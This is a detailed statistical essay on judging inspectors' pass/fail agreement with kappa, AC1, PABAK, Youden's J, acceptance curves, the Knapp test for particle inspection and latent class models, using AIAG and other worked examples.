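The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who wanted consistent labels for discussing one example. They called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for that discussion. In the example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted patient records from both cities into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of 0.208 and 0.297. The scale has small gaps, and the Winnipeg result falls into the one between "slight", which ends at 0.20, and "fair", which starts at 0.21.

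The right-hand column below illustrates the scale for inspection managers by applying the formula 1 − 0.03*k* to an inspector who judges fifty parts three times and fails a third of them.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Parts with conflicting verdicts, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect | 0 to 6 |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial | 7 to 13 |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate | 14 to 19 |
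| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair | 20 to 26 |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight | 27 to 33 |
| below 0.00 | poor | 34 or more |

An inspector can therefore change the verdict on a quarter of the parts and still show "substantial" agreement. That label may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis that two specialists make from a patient's records alone, but it seems generous for someone who checks the same dimension all day with a gauge.

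AIAG's general rule of thumb is that values above 0.75 indicate good to excellent agreement and values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement. The manual gives no derivation for these cut-offs, but both appear in a scale Fleiss published in 1981. According to AgreeStat, Fleiss's scale merges Landis and Koch's three lowest ranges into one. ISO reserves "excellent" for values above 0.9, typically requires at least 0.7, and considers a measurement system inadequate below 0.4. For the parts in the table, AIAG's upper cut-off allows conflicting verdicts on up to eight parts, while ISO's 0.9 allows three and its 0.7 allows ten.

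Landis and Koch's labels have spread well beyond their original purpose, and not always accurately. SPC for Excel (2010), a newsletter on quality statistics, credits Landis and Koch with a scale from "poor" to "very good", but those labels come from a later scale by Altman (1991). Zheng and colleagues' program automatically prints Landis and Koch's label with a matching colour, whatever the user is studying.

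SPC for Excel also shows how easily a result can cross a cut-off. It renames the inspectors but uses the same verdicts on the first thirty of the manual's fifty parts. The three kappas between inspectors fall from 0.86, 0.78 and 0.79 to 0.82, 0.75 and 0.72. Eight of the eleven disputed parts are among those thirty, so disputed parts make up a slightly larger share of the sample, and the kappa between B and C falls below 0.75.

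With all fifty parts, kappa is above 0.75 for every comparison that AIAG makes, yet the inspectors contradicted themselves on 10% to 20% of the parts. Most people would probably not expect that of inspectors with "good" agreement. Both results can be true because kappa gives partial credit for a part when two of three verdicts match, whereas these percentages give none.

AIAG says that no theory supports its guidelines for acceptable risk, which cover correct decisions, false acceptances and false rejections, and that they rest on individual "beliefs" about what will pass as acceptable. It says the decision should depend on how a wrong verdict would affect the rest of the process and the customer, which makes it "a subject matter decision – not a statistical one". Under one guideline, an inspector is unacceptable if more than 5% of defective parts get through. By the manual's reference decisions,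 A and B each pass 6.3% of defective parts and C passes 12.5%, so all three inspectors fail this guideline, although the manual describes their kappas as good in the same example.

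## Why a kappa value can mislead

Inspectors who miss defects can still get a good kappa, and competent inspectors can get one so low that a manager would want to retrain them. Kappa depends on both the inspectors' errors and the share of defective parts in the sample, and that share can matter more.

### How kappa depends on prevalence

Erdmann and colleagues describe this with a model that needs only three numbers. Let *d* be the prevalence, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The model assumes that all inspectors have the same error rates and that their errors on any one part are independent. Two inspectors agree on a good part if both pass it or both fail it, and likewise for a defective part, so the expected agreement is

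$$p_o = (1-d)\left[(1-r)^2 + r^2\right] + d\left[(1-a)^2 + a^2\right].$$

Each inspector fails a share *q* of all parts:

$$q = d(1-a) + (1-d)r.$$

Chance agreement is then *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Putting both into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

$$\kappa = \frac{d(1-d)(1-a-r)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Suppose every inspector is right 95% of the time on good and defective parts alike. Any two of them agree on 90.5% of parts, whatever the prevalence. If 1% of parts are defective, each inspector fails 5.9% of them, and most of those are good parts failed by mistake. Two people who failed 5.9% of parts at random would agree 88.9% of the time, so

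$$\kappa = \frac{0.905 - 0.889}{1 - 0.889} = 0.14.$$

The same inspectors get very different kappas at other prevalences:

| Defective parts | Parts each inspector fails | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.601 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 0.759 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.828 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.889 | 0.14 |
| 0.27% | 5.2% | 0.901 | 0.04 |

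Inspectors with error rates of 5% can reach a kappa of at most 0.81, and only when half the parts are defective. Erdmann and colleagues point out that such error rates may be acceptable for many purposes, yet when 1% of parts are defective, the inspectors' kappa would count as poor by the usual cut-offs.

They also apply the model to a study from *The Lancet* in which four physicians each examined 24 patients for signs of chest disease. For one sign, an abnormal sound when the physician taps the chest, kappa was 0.50. That value would result if 10% of patients had the sign and the physicians missed it in 8% of them and wrongly reported it in 7% of the others. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, kappa would be 0.10, although raw agreement would stay at about 87%. Most of the patients had respiratory disorders, so kappa among the general public could be only a fifth as high.

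In a factory, the prevalence of defects rarely changes while everything else stays the same. A process that makes fewer defective parts usually makes fewer borderline ones too, so the inspectors' error rates should also fall, and kappa may drop less than the table suggests. Kappa alone is not enough to work out how much less.

### Missed defects hardly change it

When defects are rare, kappa depends very little on how many of them the inspectors miss. For the inspectors with a kappa of 0.14 at 1% prevalence, doubling the false rejection rate to 10% lowers kappa to 0.07, while doubling the false acceptance rate lowers it only to 0.13. Doubling the prevalence to 2% changes kappa the most, raising it to 0.25, even though the inspectors' error rates stay the same.

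Inspectors who make very different errors can therefore get the same kappa. Someone who passes half of all defective parts but wrongly rejects only 1.2% of good ones also has a kappa of 0.14 at this prevalence. That inspector's customers would receive ten times as many defective parts. De Mast, Erdmann and Van Wieringen had already warned factories that in such cases kappa reflects the producer's risk but not the customer's.

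A second comparison by Erdmann and colleagues is weaker evidence against kappa than they suggest. In one diagnostic test, 80% of positive results and 95% of negative ones are correct, and 10% of patients have the disease. Kappa is 0.39, which counts as poor. In another, only 70% of positive results are correct, but prevalence is 25% and kappa is 0.48, which counts as fair to good. They argue that the first test may be perfectly acceptable. But in their own model, it detects only 53% of patients with the disease, while the second detects 86%. There are good reasons to prefer either test, and a single number can't show them.

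### How much kappa varies from sample to sample

Rare defects also make kappa imprecise. The table gives kappa's standard error when inspectors who are right 95% of the time judge fifty randomly chosen parts. The figures for four inspectors come from Erdmann and colleagues' simulations. Their article prints the same figures for two inspectors, apparently by mistake, so the two-inspector column uses the standard large-sample formula instead.

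| Defective parts | True kappa | Standard error, two inspectors | Standard error, four inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

With 10% defective parts and two inspectors, estimates of kappa would typically range from about 0.28 to 0.93, or from poor to excellent by AIAG's cut-offs. Adding two more inspectors barely narrows this range, because much of the uncertainty comes from the number of defective parts in the sample, which averages five but could easily be two or eight.

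Kappa values in published studies can also be very imprecise. In one study that Erdmann and colleagues discuss, four specialists watched endoscopy recordings of 51 patients and had a kappa of 0.36 for one finding. If 5% of patients had that finding, the true kappa could lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.79. Banerjee and colleagues write that the usual confidence interval for kappa is reliable only in samples much larger than most agreement studies use. They describe a better method for small samples, which Donner and Eliasziw published in 1992.

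In an extreme example from De Mast, two inspectors judge 100 parts. If both pass the same 99 parts and fail the remaining one, kappa is 1.0. If one of them also fails a second part, kappa falls to 0.66. If that inspector instead passes the part that both had failed, kappa falls to zero. The inspectors agree on 99 of 100 parts in both of these last two cases.

If both inspectors pass everything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI-generated answers, notes that kappa is undefined in this case. Researchers sometimes report a number anyway. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa is 0.00 for both. Zero is correct for the first attribute if one rater gave every model the same score, but it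 can't be correct for the second, because kappa is either 1 or undefined when raters agree completely.

### The quarrel over "chance"

Feinstein and Cicchetti made these problems famous in 1990 as the paradoxes of kappa. Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, and Cohen's kappa can be higher when inspectors are unequally strict. For example, if two inspectors agree on 60% of parts, kappa is 0.29 when one fails 20% of parts and the other fails 60%, but only 0.17 when each fails 40%. Banerjee and colleagues therefore advise analysts to first compare how often each inspector fails parts.

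Kappa corrects for chance because an inspector can agree with others often without judging the parts. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, observers B and C both match observer A on 80% of subjects, but C answers "no" every time. Harkins (2026), in *Cohen’s Kappa*, makes the same point for factories, where an inspector who passes everything is right 95% of the time if 95% of parts are good.

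Harkins then mistakes kappa for a corrected percentage. In his example, two inspectors agree on 26 of 35 parts, or 74.3%, and kappa is 0.356. He concludes that their "true agreement" is only 35.6%. But kappa is a share of only the 14 or so parts on which the inspectors could have improved on chance, so it can't replace the 74.3%, which is a share of all 35.

Erdmann and colleagues object to the idea of chance agreement itself. Nobody makes the random verdicts that the formula assumes, so they call any claim about their distribution "hopelessly arbitrary". They see no reason why an inspector who couldn't see the parts would fail the same number as one who could. The real failure rate also depends partly on how many parts are defective, which a blind inspector couldn't know.

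Kappa can mislead when someone uses it to compare two methods. Naranjo and co-workers, who studied adverse drug reactions, compared the kappa of their new classification method with that of ordinary clinical judgment. Each kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance under its own method. If doctors use the categories in different proportions under the two methods, a kappa of zero corresponds to a different level of raw agreement for each, and a higher kappa need not mean that doctors agree more often.

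### Kappa as a measure of reliability

Analysts can keep the formula despite these objections if they interpret it as the share of the verdicts' variance that comes from real differences between parts, rather than as a correction for chance. It then measures how well the verdicts separate the parts in a particular population. Erdmann and colleagues recommend this interpretation and extend it to more than two categories by replacing the variance with the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts differ. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that four indices, including Cohen's kappa, can be interpreted either as corrections for chance or as shares of variance.

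Seen this way, the kappa of 0.14 makes sense. Out of 10,000 parts with 1% defective, an inspector who is right 95% of the time rejects 590, of which 95 are defective and 495 are good. A second, equally skilled inspector who checks those 590 parts will reject only about 115. The two inspectors agree on 90.5% of all parts but on only about a fifth of the first one's rejections. The low kappa is a fair warning to a manager deciding whether to scrap rejected parts without rechecking them.

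Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, also defend kappa. They consider its problems exaggerated and argue that any reasonable measure must take prevalence into account. Agreement on 80% of cases would be respectable for two raters who use both answers equally often, but it is the lowest possible for two raters who each rate 90% of cases positive.

The defence applies only to a random sample from a clearly defined population, so it doesn't apply to the kappa of 0.86 between AIAG's inspectors A and B, who judged partly hand-picked parts. Even a correct kappa for a defined population doesn't show which kind of error the inspectors make, or how they would perform on parts from a different population.

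### Other baselines

Some statisticians keep the structure of the formula and replace chance agreement with a different baseline. The simplest choice assumes that a blind inspector would use every category equally often. With *c* categories, chance agreement is 1/*c*, and the index is

$$\kappa_{\text{unif}} = \frac{p_o - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}.$$

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the uniform index in 1954. For pass/fail verdicts it reduces to 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced in 1993, has the same formula when there are two categories. Erdmann and colleagues suggest the uniform index as an option when one category is much more common than the other. They argue that its zero has a clear meaning, because in their model the lowest agreement any set of verdicts can have is 1/*c*,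 where *c* is the number of categories.

Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, proposed another index, AC1, in the early 2000s:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2q(1-q)}{1 - 2q(1-q)}.$$

Here *q* is the share of parts that the two inspectors fail, on average. Gwet assumes that inspectors are certain about some parts and flip a coin for the rest. If at least one of them flips a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of such parts. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it by 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 100% when inspectors fail half the parts and close to zero when they fail almost none.

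The approximation can be far off. For AIAG's inspectors A and B, it implies that at least one was guessing on 88% of parts, although all nine verdicts agree on 78% of parts. Vach and Gerke also observe that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the probability that two unrelated inspectors with the same failure rate disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. For a given raw agreement, kappa falls as one verdict becomes more common, while AC1 rises.

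The next table compares the three indices. The first row uses AIAG's data, and the last row puts an example from Vach and Gerke in factory terms. The other rows follow from the formulas.

| Pair of inspectors | Raw agreement | Kappa | Uniform index or PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAG's A and B | 94% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Both right 95% of the time, half the parts defective | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
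| Both right 95% of the time, 1% defective | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Both pass half the defective parts and reject 5% of good ones, 1% defective | 90.1% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Each rejects 10% of parts at random | 82% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Each rejects 10% of parts, never the same ones | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

For A and B, the choice of index hardly matters because about a third of the parts in AIAG's sample are defective. When only 1% of parts are defective, competent inspectors no longer appear to fail under the uniform index or AC1, partly because both indices give almost everyone a high score. If the inspectors miss half of all defects instead of 5%, the uniform index falls by only 0.01 and AC1 by even less, so both are worse than kappa at revealing missed defects. AC1 is 0.78 for inspectors who reject parts at random and 0.76 for inspectors who never both reject the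 same part.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated data. When raters gave unrelated answers and used one answer 80% of the time, kappa averaged about zero, PABAK 0.36 and AC1 0.53. Zero means something different in each index, so Menzner and Leidner don't regard the positive averages as errors. However, a positive PABAK or AC1 is not evidence that the raters looked at the items.

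Their other example concerns checklists. Three people marked four sentences from news articles for 31 types of bias, and 20 of the types were never used. With every box counted, AC1 is 0.90 and PABAK is 0.83. Without the unused types, they fall to 0.65 and 0.52, while kappa stays at 0.23. A factory could raise AC1 and PABAK by listing defects on its inspection form that never occur. Agreement about empty boxes is sometimes worth counting, as when aircraft engineers tick off possible faults, but only if the engineers check for each one.

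When the verdict depends on a continuous property, such as the length of a scratch, the tetrachoric correlation is another option. It assumes that each inspector forms an impression on a normally distributed scale and fails anything beyond a personal limit, and it estimates how closely the two inspectors' impressions are related. Banerjee and colleagues report the argument that kappa is unsuitable for such data because borderline items cause trouble for every rater, so the raters' errors are not independent. However, the tetrachoric correlation does not penalise inspectors for setting different limits, which is a serious drawback for a factory because customers would complain about that difference.

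### Choosing among them

Use of AC1 has grown quickly. Vach and Gerke counted three citations of Gwet's main article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They attribute some of this growth to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a case study of personality disorders that Gwet co-authored. It applied Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, and many later studies copied this practice. Vach and Gerke object because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa for the same data, so the same data tend to get a more favorable label. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives radiologists the same warning.

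Several studies from 2026 use AC1 because their data are lopsided. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compares people's and a language model's judgments of whether documents are relevant to a search. It uses AC1 as its main index because kappa falls towards zero in groups where nearly all documents get the same label. That is a drawback of kappa, but in such groups a model that assigned labels at random, in the right proportions, would also get a high AC1.

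*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for the same reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. These are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale and AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) justifies AC1 by stating that its chance term doesn't depend on how often raters use each category, but the formula shows that it does.

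Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main index before seeing the results, since the indices measure different things and a researcher could otherwise pick the most favourable one. They also recommend reporting raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other index. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for researchers who label text, adds confidence intervals to the list. For pass/fail inspection, the most useful addition is probably the share of one inspector's rejections that another confirms, because it shows when inspectors agree on nearly everything except the defects.

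If reference decisions exist, there is little reason to use any of these indices to judge an inspector's accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answer is known. They recommend Youden's *J*, which in the notation used here is

$$J = 1 - a - r.$$

*J* is 0.90 for an inspector who is right 95% of the time, whatever the prevalence. The model's formula for kappa multiplies the square of *J* by a factor that depends on the population. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and defective items judged correctly, ranks inspectors in the same order as *J*.

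In one example, Collot and colleagues compare two automated judges that look for rule violations in 1,000 responses from AI models, 83 of which break the rules. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. A has the higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49), but B has the higher kappa with the reference (0.42 against 0.38) and is right more often overall. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models break the rules, and a judge with a higher *J* preserves more of the difference between the models' violation rates. Someone who had to investigate every alarm might reasonably choose B.

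*J* gives the two error rates equal weight, which few factories would want, so reporting both rates alongside it is safer. An analyst needs enough defective parts to estimate the false acceptance rate, and a small random sample may contain none. Without reference decisions, the analyst needs a latent class model to estimate either rate.

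## Estimating false acceptances and false rejections

When every part in a study has a reference decision, an analyst can calculate the false acceptance and false rejection rates by counting. In AIAG's example, inspector A gave 48 verdicts on sixteen defective parts, and three of those verdicts were passes, so the false acceptance rate was 6.3%.

### Rates from a known reference

AIAG considers an inspector acceptable if their false acceptance rate is at most 2% and their false rejection rate is at most 5%. An inspector who accepts more than 5% of defective parts or rejects more than 10% of good ones is unacceptable, and anyone in between is marginal. The table applies these limits twice, first with the manual's reference decisions and then with parts 22 and 26 counted as good, as their measurements imply.

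| Inspector | False acceptances, manual's reference | False rejections, manual's reference | False acceptances, corrected | False rejections, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3% (unacceptable) | 4.9% (acceptable) | 2.4% (marginal) | 8.3% (marginal) |
| B | 6.3% (unacceptable) | 2.0% (acceptable) | 4.8% (marginal) | 6.5% (marginal) |
| C | 12.5% (unacceptable) | 8.8% (marginal) | 7.1% (unacceptable) | 11.1% (unacceptable) |

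Errors in the reference decisions are most likely on parts close to a limit, and they also do the most harm there. In this study, correcting two of the 50 reference decisions changes five of the six ratings. Both parts are close to the upper limit, and the inspectors failed them in 12 of 18 trials and passed them in the other 6. If the parts are defective, those 6 passes are half of the study's 12 false acceptances. If the parts are good, the 12 failures are among its 28 false rejections.

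The rates are also imprecise. Even if the 48 verdicts were independent, three misses would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The verdicts came from only sixteen parts, so the uncertainty is probably greater. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, an inspector would have to judge 149 defective parts without missing one. AIAG's team uses the ratings as a reason to ask whether the inspectors need better training, whether the factory could improve their working conditions and, above all, whether the customer accepts these risks.

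How far to trust a rejection also depends on how common defects are, which the two rates don't measure. In the process AIAG starts with, 88% of B's rejections would be right, compared with only 11% at a defect rate of 0.27%. Even if B caught every defect, the 11% would rise only to 12%, because good parts so outnumber defective ones that most rejections would still be wrong. A and C fail more good parts than B does, so at that defect rate only 5% of A's rejections and 3% of C's would be right.

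B's inspections would still be useful. Only about one in 5,800 of the parts that B passed would be defective, compared with one in 370 before inspection.

All these figures depend on B's error rates staying the same in the better process, which is doubtful because that process would make fewer borderline parts.

### The acceptance curve

For a measurable property such as length, an analyst can plot each part's chance of passing against its true value. A real gauge gives an S-shaped curve at each limit, where a perfect gauge would give a vertical step. A steep curve means the gauge is consistent. The value at which a part passes half the time is the gauge's actual limit, which may differ from the one on the drawing.

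AIAG describes a quick way to estimate the width of the uncertain region. The analyst sorts the fifty parts by size and, near each limit, finds the last part that everyone accepted and the first that everyone rejected. Near the upper limit, these parts measure 0.5427 and 0.5662, which are 0.0234 apart. Near the lower limit, the distance is 0.0241. The average distance is 24% of the tolerance, which is the 0.100 between the two limits. AIAG treats this average as six standard deviations of measurement error, so that a team can compare a pass/fail gauge with one that gives numbers.

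AIAG created the data with a measurement system whose true figure was 25%, so the estimate of 24% is very close, though partly by luck. The disputed parts cover only about 17% of the tolerance on average, and the rest is the gap between them and their nearest undisputed neighbours. More trials would also tend to widen the gray zone, because an extra verdict can make a unanimous part disputed, and a disputed part stays disputed however many verdicts are added.

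AIAG's more careful method estimates the curve itself. An analyst takes at least eight parts of known, evenly spaced sizes and runs each through the gauge twenty times. The smallest part must fail every time, the largest must pass every time, and at least six others must pass between one and nineteen times. If fewer than six do, the analyst adds parts from the size range where results change from fail to pass.

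In AIAG's example, the lower limit is −0.010. The first eight parts include only two with mixed results, so the team adds four more, which makes 240 inspections in all. These are the results around the limit:

| True size | Passes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| −0.016 | 0 |
| −0.015 | 1 |
| −0.014 | 3 |
| −0.013 | 5 |
| −0.012 | 8 |
| −0.011 | 16 |
| −0.0105 | 18 |
| −0.010 | 20 |

The analyst plots the pass rates on normal probability paper, which turns an S-shaped normal curve into a straight line, and draws the best line through them. The line reaches 50% at −0.0123, so the gauge's actual limit is 0.0023 too low. The sizes that pass 0.5% and 99.5% of the time are 0.0079 apart, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0014 after a correction for using only twenty trials. This 0.0023 bias is far too large to be due to chance, with a test statistic of 9.84 against a threshold of about 2.1.

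A part exactly at the limit passed all twenty times, and one that was too small by 0.002 still passed eight times. An agreement study would mostly have revealed the inconsistency on the second part, but the curve also shows that the gauge applies the limit in the wrong place. AIAG assumes that the gauge has the same bias throughout its range, which puts its actual upper limit at 0.0077 instead of 0.010. The gauge would therefore be too lenient at the lower limit and too strict at the upper. The assumption avoids a second study, but only measurements near the upper limit could confirm it.

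Minitab gives a similar example with ten bolts and a lower limit of −0.020. A bolt at −0.030 passed eight times out of twenty and one at −0.025 passed twelve times, so that gauge is also too lenient. Both examples use automatic gauges, whereas a person who saw the same bolt twenty times would probably remember it.

The curve also helps show how error rates change when a process improves. This example assumes a gauge with a gray zone that is 24% of the tolerance, no bias and normally distributed errors, and part sizes that follow a normal distribution centred between the limits. The table compares the original and improved processes from AIAG's calculation about inspector B.

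| | Original process | Improved process |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 13% | 0.27% |
| False acceptance rate | 8% | 21% |
| False rejection rate | 1.6% | 0.14% |
| Rejected parts that are truly defective | 90% | 61% |

The gauge is the same in both columns. In the improved process, few good parts come close to a limit, so the gauge rejects far fewer of them. The few remaining defective parts are mostly just outside the limits, and about a fifth of them pass. Most rejections would still be correct, compared with only 11% when AIAG keeps B's error rates fixed. AIAG's warning about rare defects is still sound, but its figure is probably too low for a gauge that checks a dimension.

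It may be more realistic for visual defects, where an inspector can mistake dust or a reflection for a flaw on a perfect part. Erdmann and De Mast (2012), in *Assessment of binary inspection with a hybrid measurand*, studied people who check laptop screens for scratches. A scratch can have any size above zero, but unscratched screens have no scratch to measure, so they all sit at a single point. Erdmann and De Mast call this mixture a hybrid and argue that standard logistic regression, the usual way of fitting an S-shaped curve, doesn't suit it.

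A made-up example shows one reason. Suppose inspectors reject half of all screens with a 2 mm scratch and 95% of those with a 4 mm scratch. The logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so a curve through those two points must give a 5% rejection rate for unscratched screens. The true rate might be only 0.1%, since mistaking a reflection for a scratch has little to do with how well people see small scratches. Erdmann and De Mast compare several other curves and conclude that many current methods are unsuitable for hybrids. They call this remarkable because hybrid inspections, which also include leak tests, are so common in industry.

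### The Knapp test for injectable drugs

Inspectors of injectable medicines look for particles in the liquid. A tiny piece of glass may be visible only when it drifts through the light, so the same person can reject a vial and then pass it. In 1940 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alleged that ampoules from Bristol Labs contained visible particles. Knapp (1999) recounts in *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection* that the experienced inspector who had reported the particles was asked on the witness stand to pick out the contaminated ampoules. The inspector couldn't, and the court dismissed the case.

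Julius Knapp described each container by the share of inspections in which people reject it. He and Harold Kushner published the method in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). The drug company Schering-Plough had built a semi-automated inspection system to clear a backlog of a life-saving antibiotic, and had to show that it worked at least as well as people. Until then, inspectors had sorted containers by rule of thumb into "good-good", "gray" and "bad-bad", labels that the new method replaced with measured probabilities of rejection.

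A study described by the pharmaceutical association A3P (2023) used a test kit containing several types of particle in a range of sizes, including fragments of piston seal between 50 and 1,000 micrometres across. Five inspectors each went through the kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts on every container. Containers rejected less than 30% of the time went into the acceptance zone, those rejected at least 70% of the time into the reject zone, and the rest into the gray zone.

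The analyst compares the machine with the inspectors using only the containers in the reject zone, so the machine is not penalized for missing particles that people usually miss too. The analyst calculates the inspectors' average rejection rate for these containers, and the machine passes if its own average is at least as high.

This makes the test practical but limits what a good result means. A vial can count as acceptable even though it contains a particle that inspectors notice in one inspection out of five. Knapp and optics researchers at the University of Rochester translated rejection probabilities into a physical particle size so that the standard wouldn't depend entirely on human eyesight.

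The benchmark is slightly too high if the analyst uses the same verdicts to choose the reject zone and to measure the inspectors' performance. For example, a container with a true rejection rate of 70% enters the reject zone after ten inspections only if it is rejected at least seven times, and its observed rate in those cases averages 79%. With 50 inspections, the average is about 75%. A machine exactly as good as the inspectors would reject this container only 70% of the time, so it would look worse than they did. Measuring the inspectors' performance from a second round of manual inspection would remove the problem.

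*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the ECA Foundation, a European pharmaceutical organisation, describes current practice. It recommends at least ten inspections of the kit by the machine and the same number by people. Knapp's work set an upper limit of 25% for defective containers, but kits usually contain about 10%, because people who see many defects may start to reject too readily. The guide compares results within each defect category, so that a machine can't make up for missing one kind of defect by finding more of another.

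They allow a manufacturer to leave out the good containers when it tests a machine against fixed detection rates, since a machine doesn't develop this bias, but that test can't measure false rejections. For human inspectors, they suggest a limit of 5% to 10% on false rejections and require each new inspector to find every critical defect in the kit.

### Error rates without a reference

Sometimes inspectors' verdicts can be checked with certainty only by cutting the part open or by taking a measurement that costs more than the part. The analyst may then have only the verdicts themselves. A latent class model assumes that each part is either good or defective but that its true state is unknown. The analyst fits the model to find the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

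Suppose inspectors A, B and C each judge every part once. There are eight possible patterns, from three passes to three fails. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the eighth follows from the other seven. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence *d*, a false acceptance rate *a* for each inspector and a false rejection rate *r* for each. If errors on any one part are independent, the frequency of three fails is

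$$P(\text{FFF}) = d(1-a_A)(1-a_B)(1-a_C) + (1-d)\,r_A r_B r_C.$$

The first term covers defective parts that all three correctly fail, and the second covers good parts that all three wrongly fail. The other patterns have similar equations, which gives seven equations for seven unknowns.

An example with 1,000 parts shows why the equations have a useful solution. Let 200 parts be defective, and let each inspector miss 10% of defective parts and fail 5% of good ones. The expected numbers are:

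| Verdicts | Defective parts | Good parts | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fails | 145.8 | 0.1 | 145.9 |
| Two fails, one pass | 48.6 | 5.7 | 54.3 |
| One fail, two passes | 5.4 | 108.3 | 113.7 |
| Three passes | 0.2 | 685.9 | 686.1 |

The analyst sees only the last column, split by who gave which verdict. A and B both fail 164 parts, nearly all of them defective, and C passes 18 of those, or 11%, close to its true false acceptance rate of 10%. A and B both pass 724 parts, and C fails 38 of those, or 5.2%, close to its true false rejection rate of 5%. Any two inspectors who agree can therefore serve as a rough reference for the third. The model makes these comparisons for all three inspectors at once and allows for the few parts that two inspectors both misjudge.

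Two inspectors aren't enough to estimate the error rates, because they provide three independent frequencies for five unknowns. One inspector who judges each part three times is enough, since there are then only three unknowns. The analyst must also assume that inspectors reject defective parts more often than good ones. Otherwise the equations have a second solution in which the good and defective parts are swapped.

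Van Wieringen and De Mast (2008), in *Measurement system analysis for binary data*, used this kind of model to measure repeatability and reproducibility without reference values. They compared two ways of estimating the error rates and gave advice on sample sizes and checking the model. With three inspectors and one trial each, the model can hardly be checked, because its seven unknowns can usually fit the seven frequencies exactly even if the assumptions are wrong. Four inspectors provide fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, leaving six degrees of freedom for testing the model.

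### Why borderline parts mislead the model

The model assumes that every defective part is equally hard to spot and that verdicts on the same part are independent once its true state is known. In their 2014 discussion, Danila and colleagues point out that critics mostly attack the independence assumption, although the equal-difficulty assumption is harder to defend. They stress that this independence does not depend on how the team runs the study. Random order and hidden part numbers prevent inspectors from copying earlier verdicts, but they can't make all parts equally difficult.

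Unequal difficulty is enough to break independence. Imagine that half of all defective parts have a deep scratch that nobody misses, and half have a faint one that every inspector misses half the time. The average false acceptance rate is 25%. If all defective parts had that rate, three inspectors would all pass only 1.6% of them. In reality, they all pass one in eight of the faintly scratched parts, or 6.3% of all defective ones. In general, if the false acceptance rate varies from part to part, the chance that two inspectors both pass a defective part is

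$$\text{(average rate)}^2 + \text{variance of the rate}.$$

The model has no variance term, so it has to fit the extra agreement in some other way, such as by counting some faintly scratched parts as good. It can also count good parts as defective if inspectors often fail them.

AIAG's fifty parts provide a test because their true sizes are known. The bottom row of the table comes from fitting the simplest latent class model to the nine verdicts on each part. This model assumes that all three inspectors have the same two error rates. The other rows use the manual's reference decisions and the measured sizes.

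| Basis | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sizes | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Manual's reference decisions | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Latent class model | 14% | 3% |

The model's estimate of the false acceptance rate is nearly three times the actual rate, and its estimate of the false rejection rate is about a third of the actual rate. It classifies four good parts (6, 21, 22 and 26) as defective because the inspectors rejected each of them in four to seven of the nine trials, which would almost never happen to good parts with a fixed, low error rate. Someone who relied on this result would tell the inspectors to be stricter, although they already reject too many good parts.

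This is a hard test because there are only fifty parts and so many are borderline. But Spencer, a statistician at Northwestern University, describes the same problem more generally. The two groups that a latent class model finds will in practice differ from the true ones, which affects the error rates.

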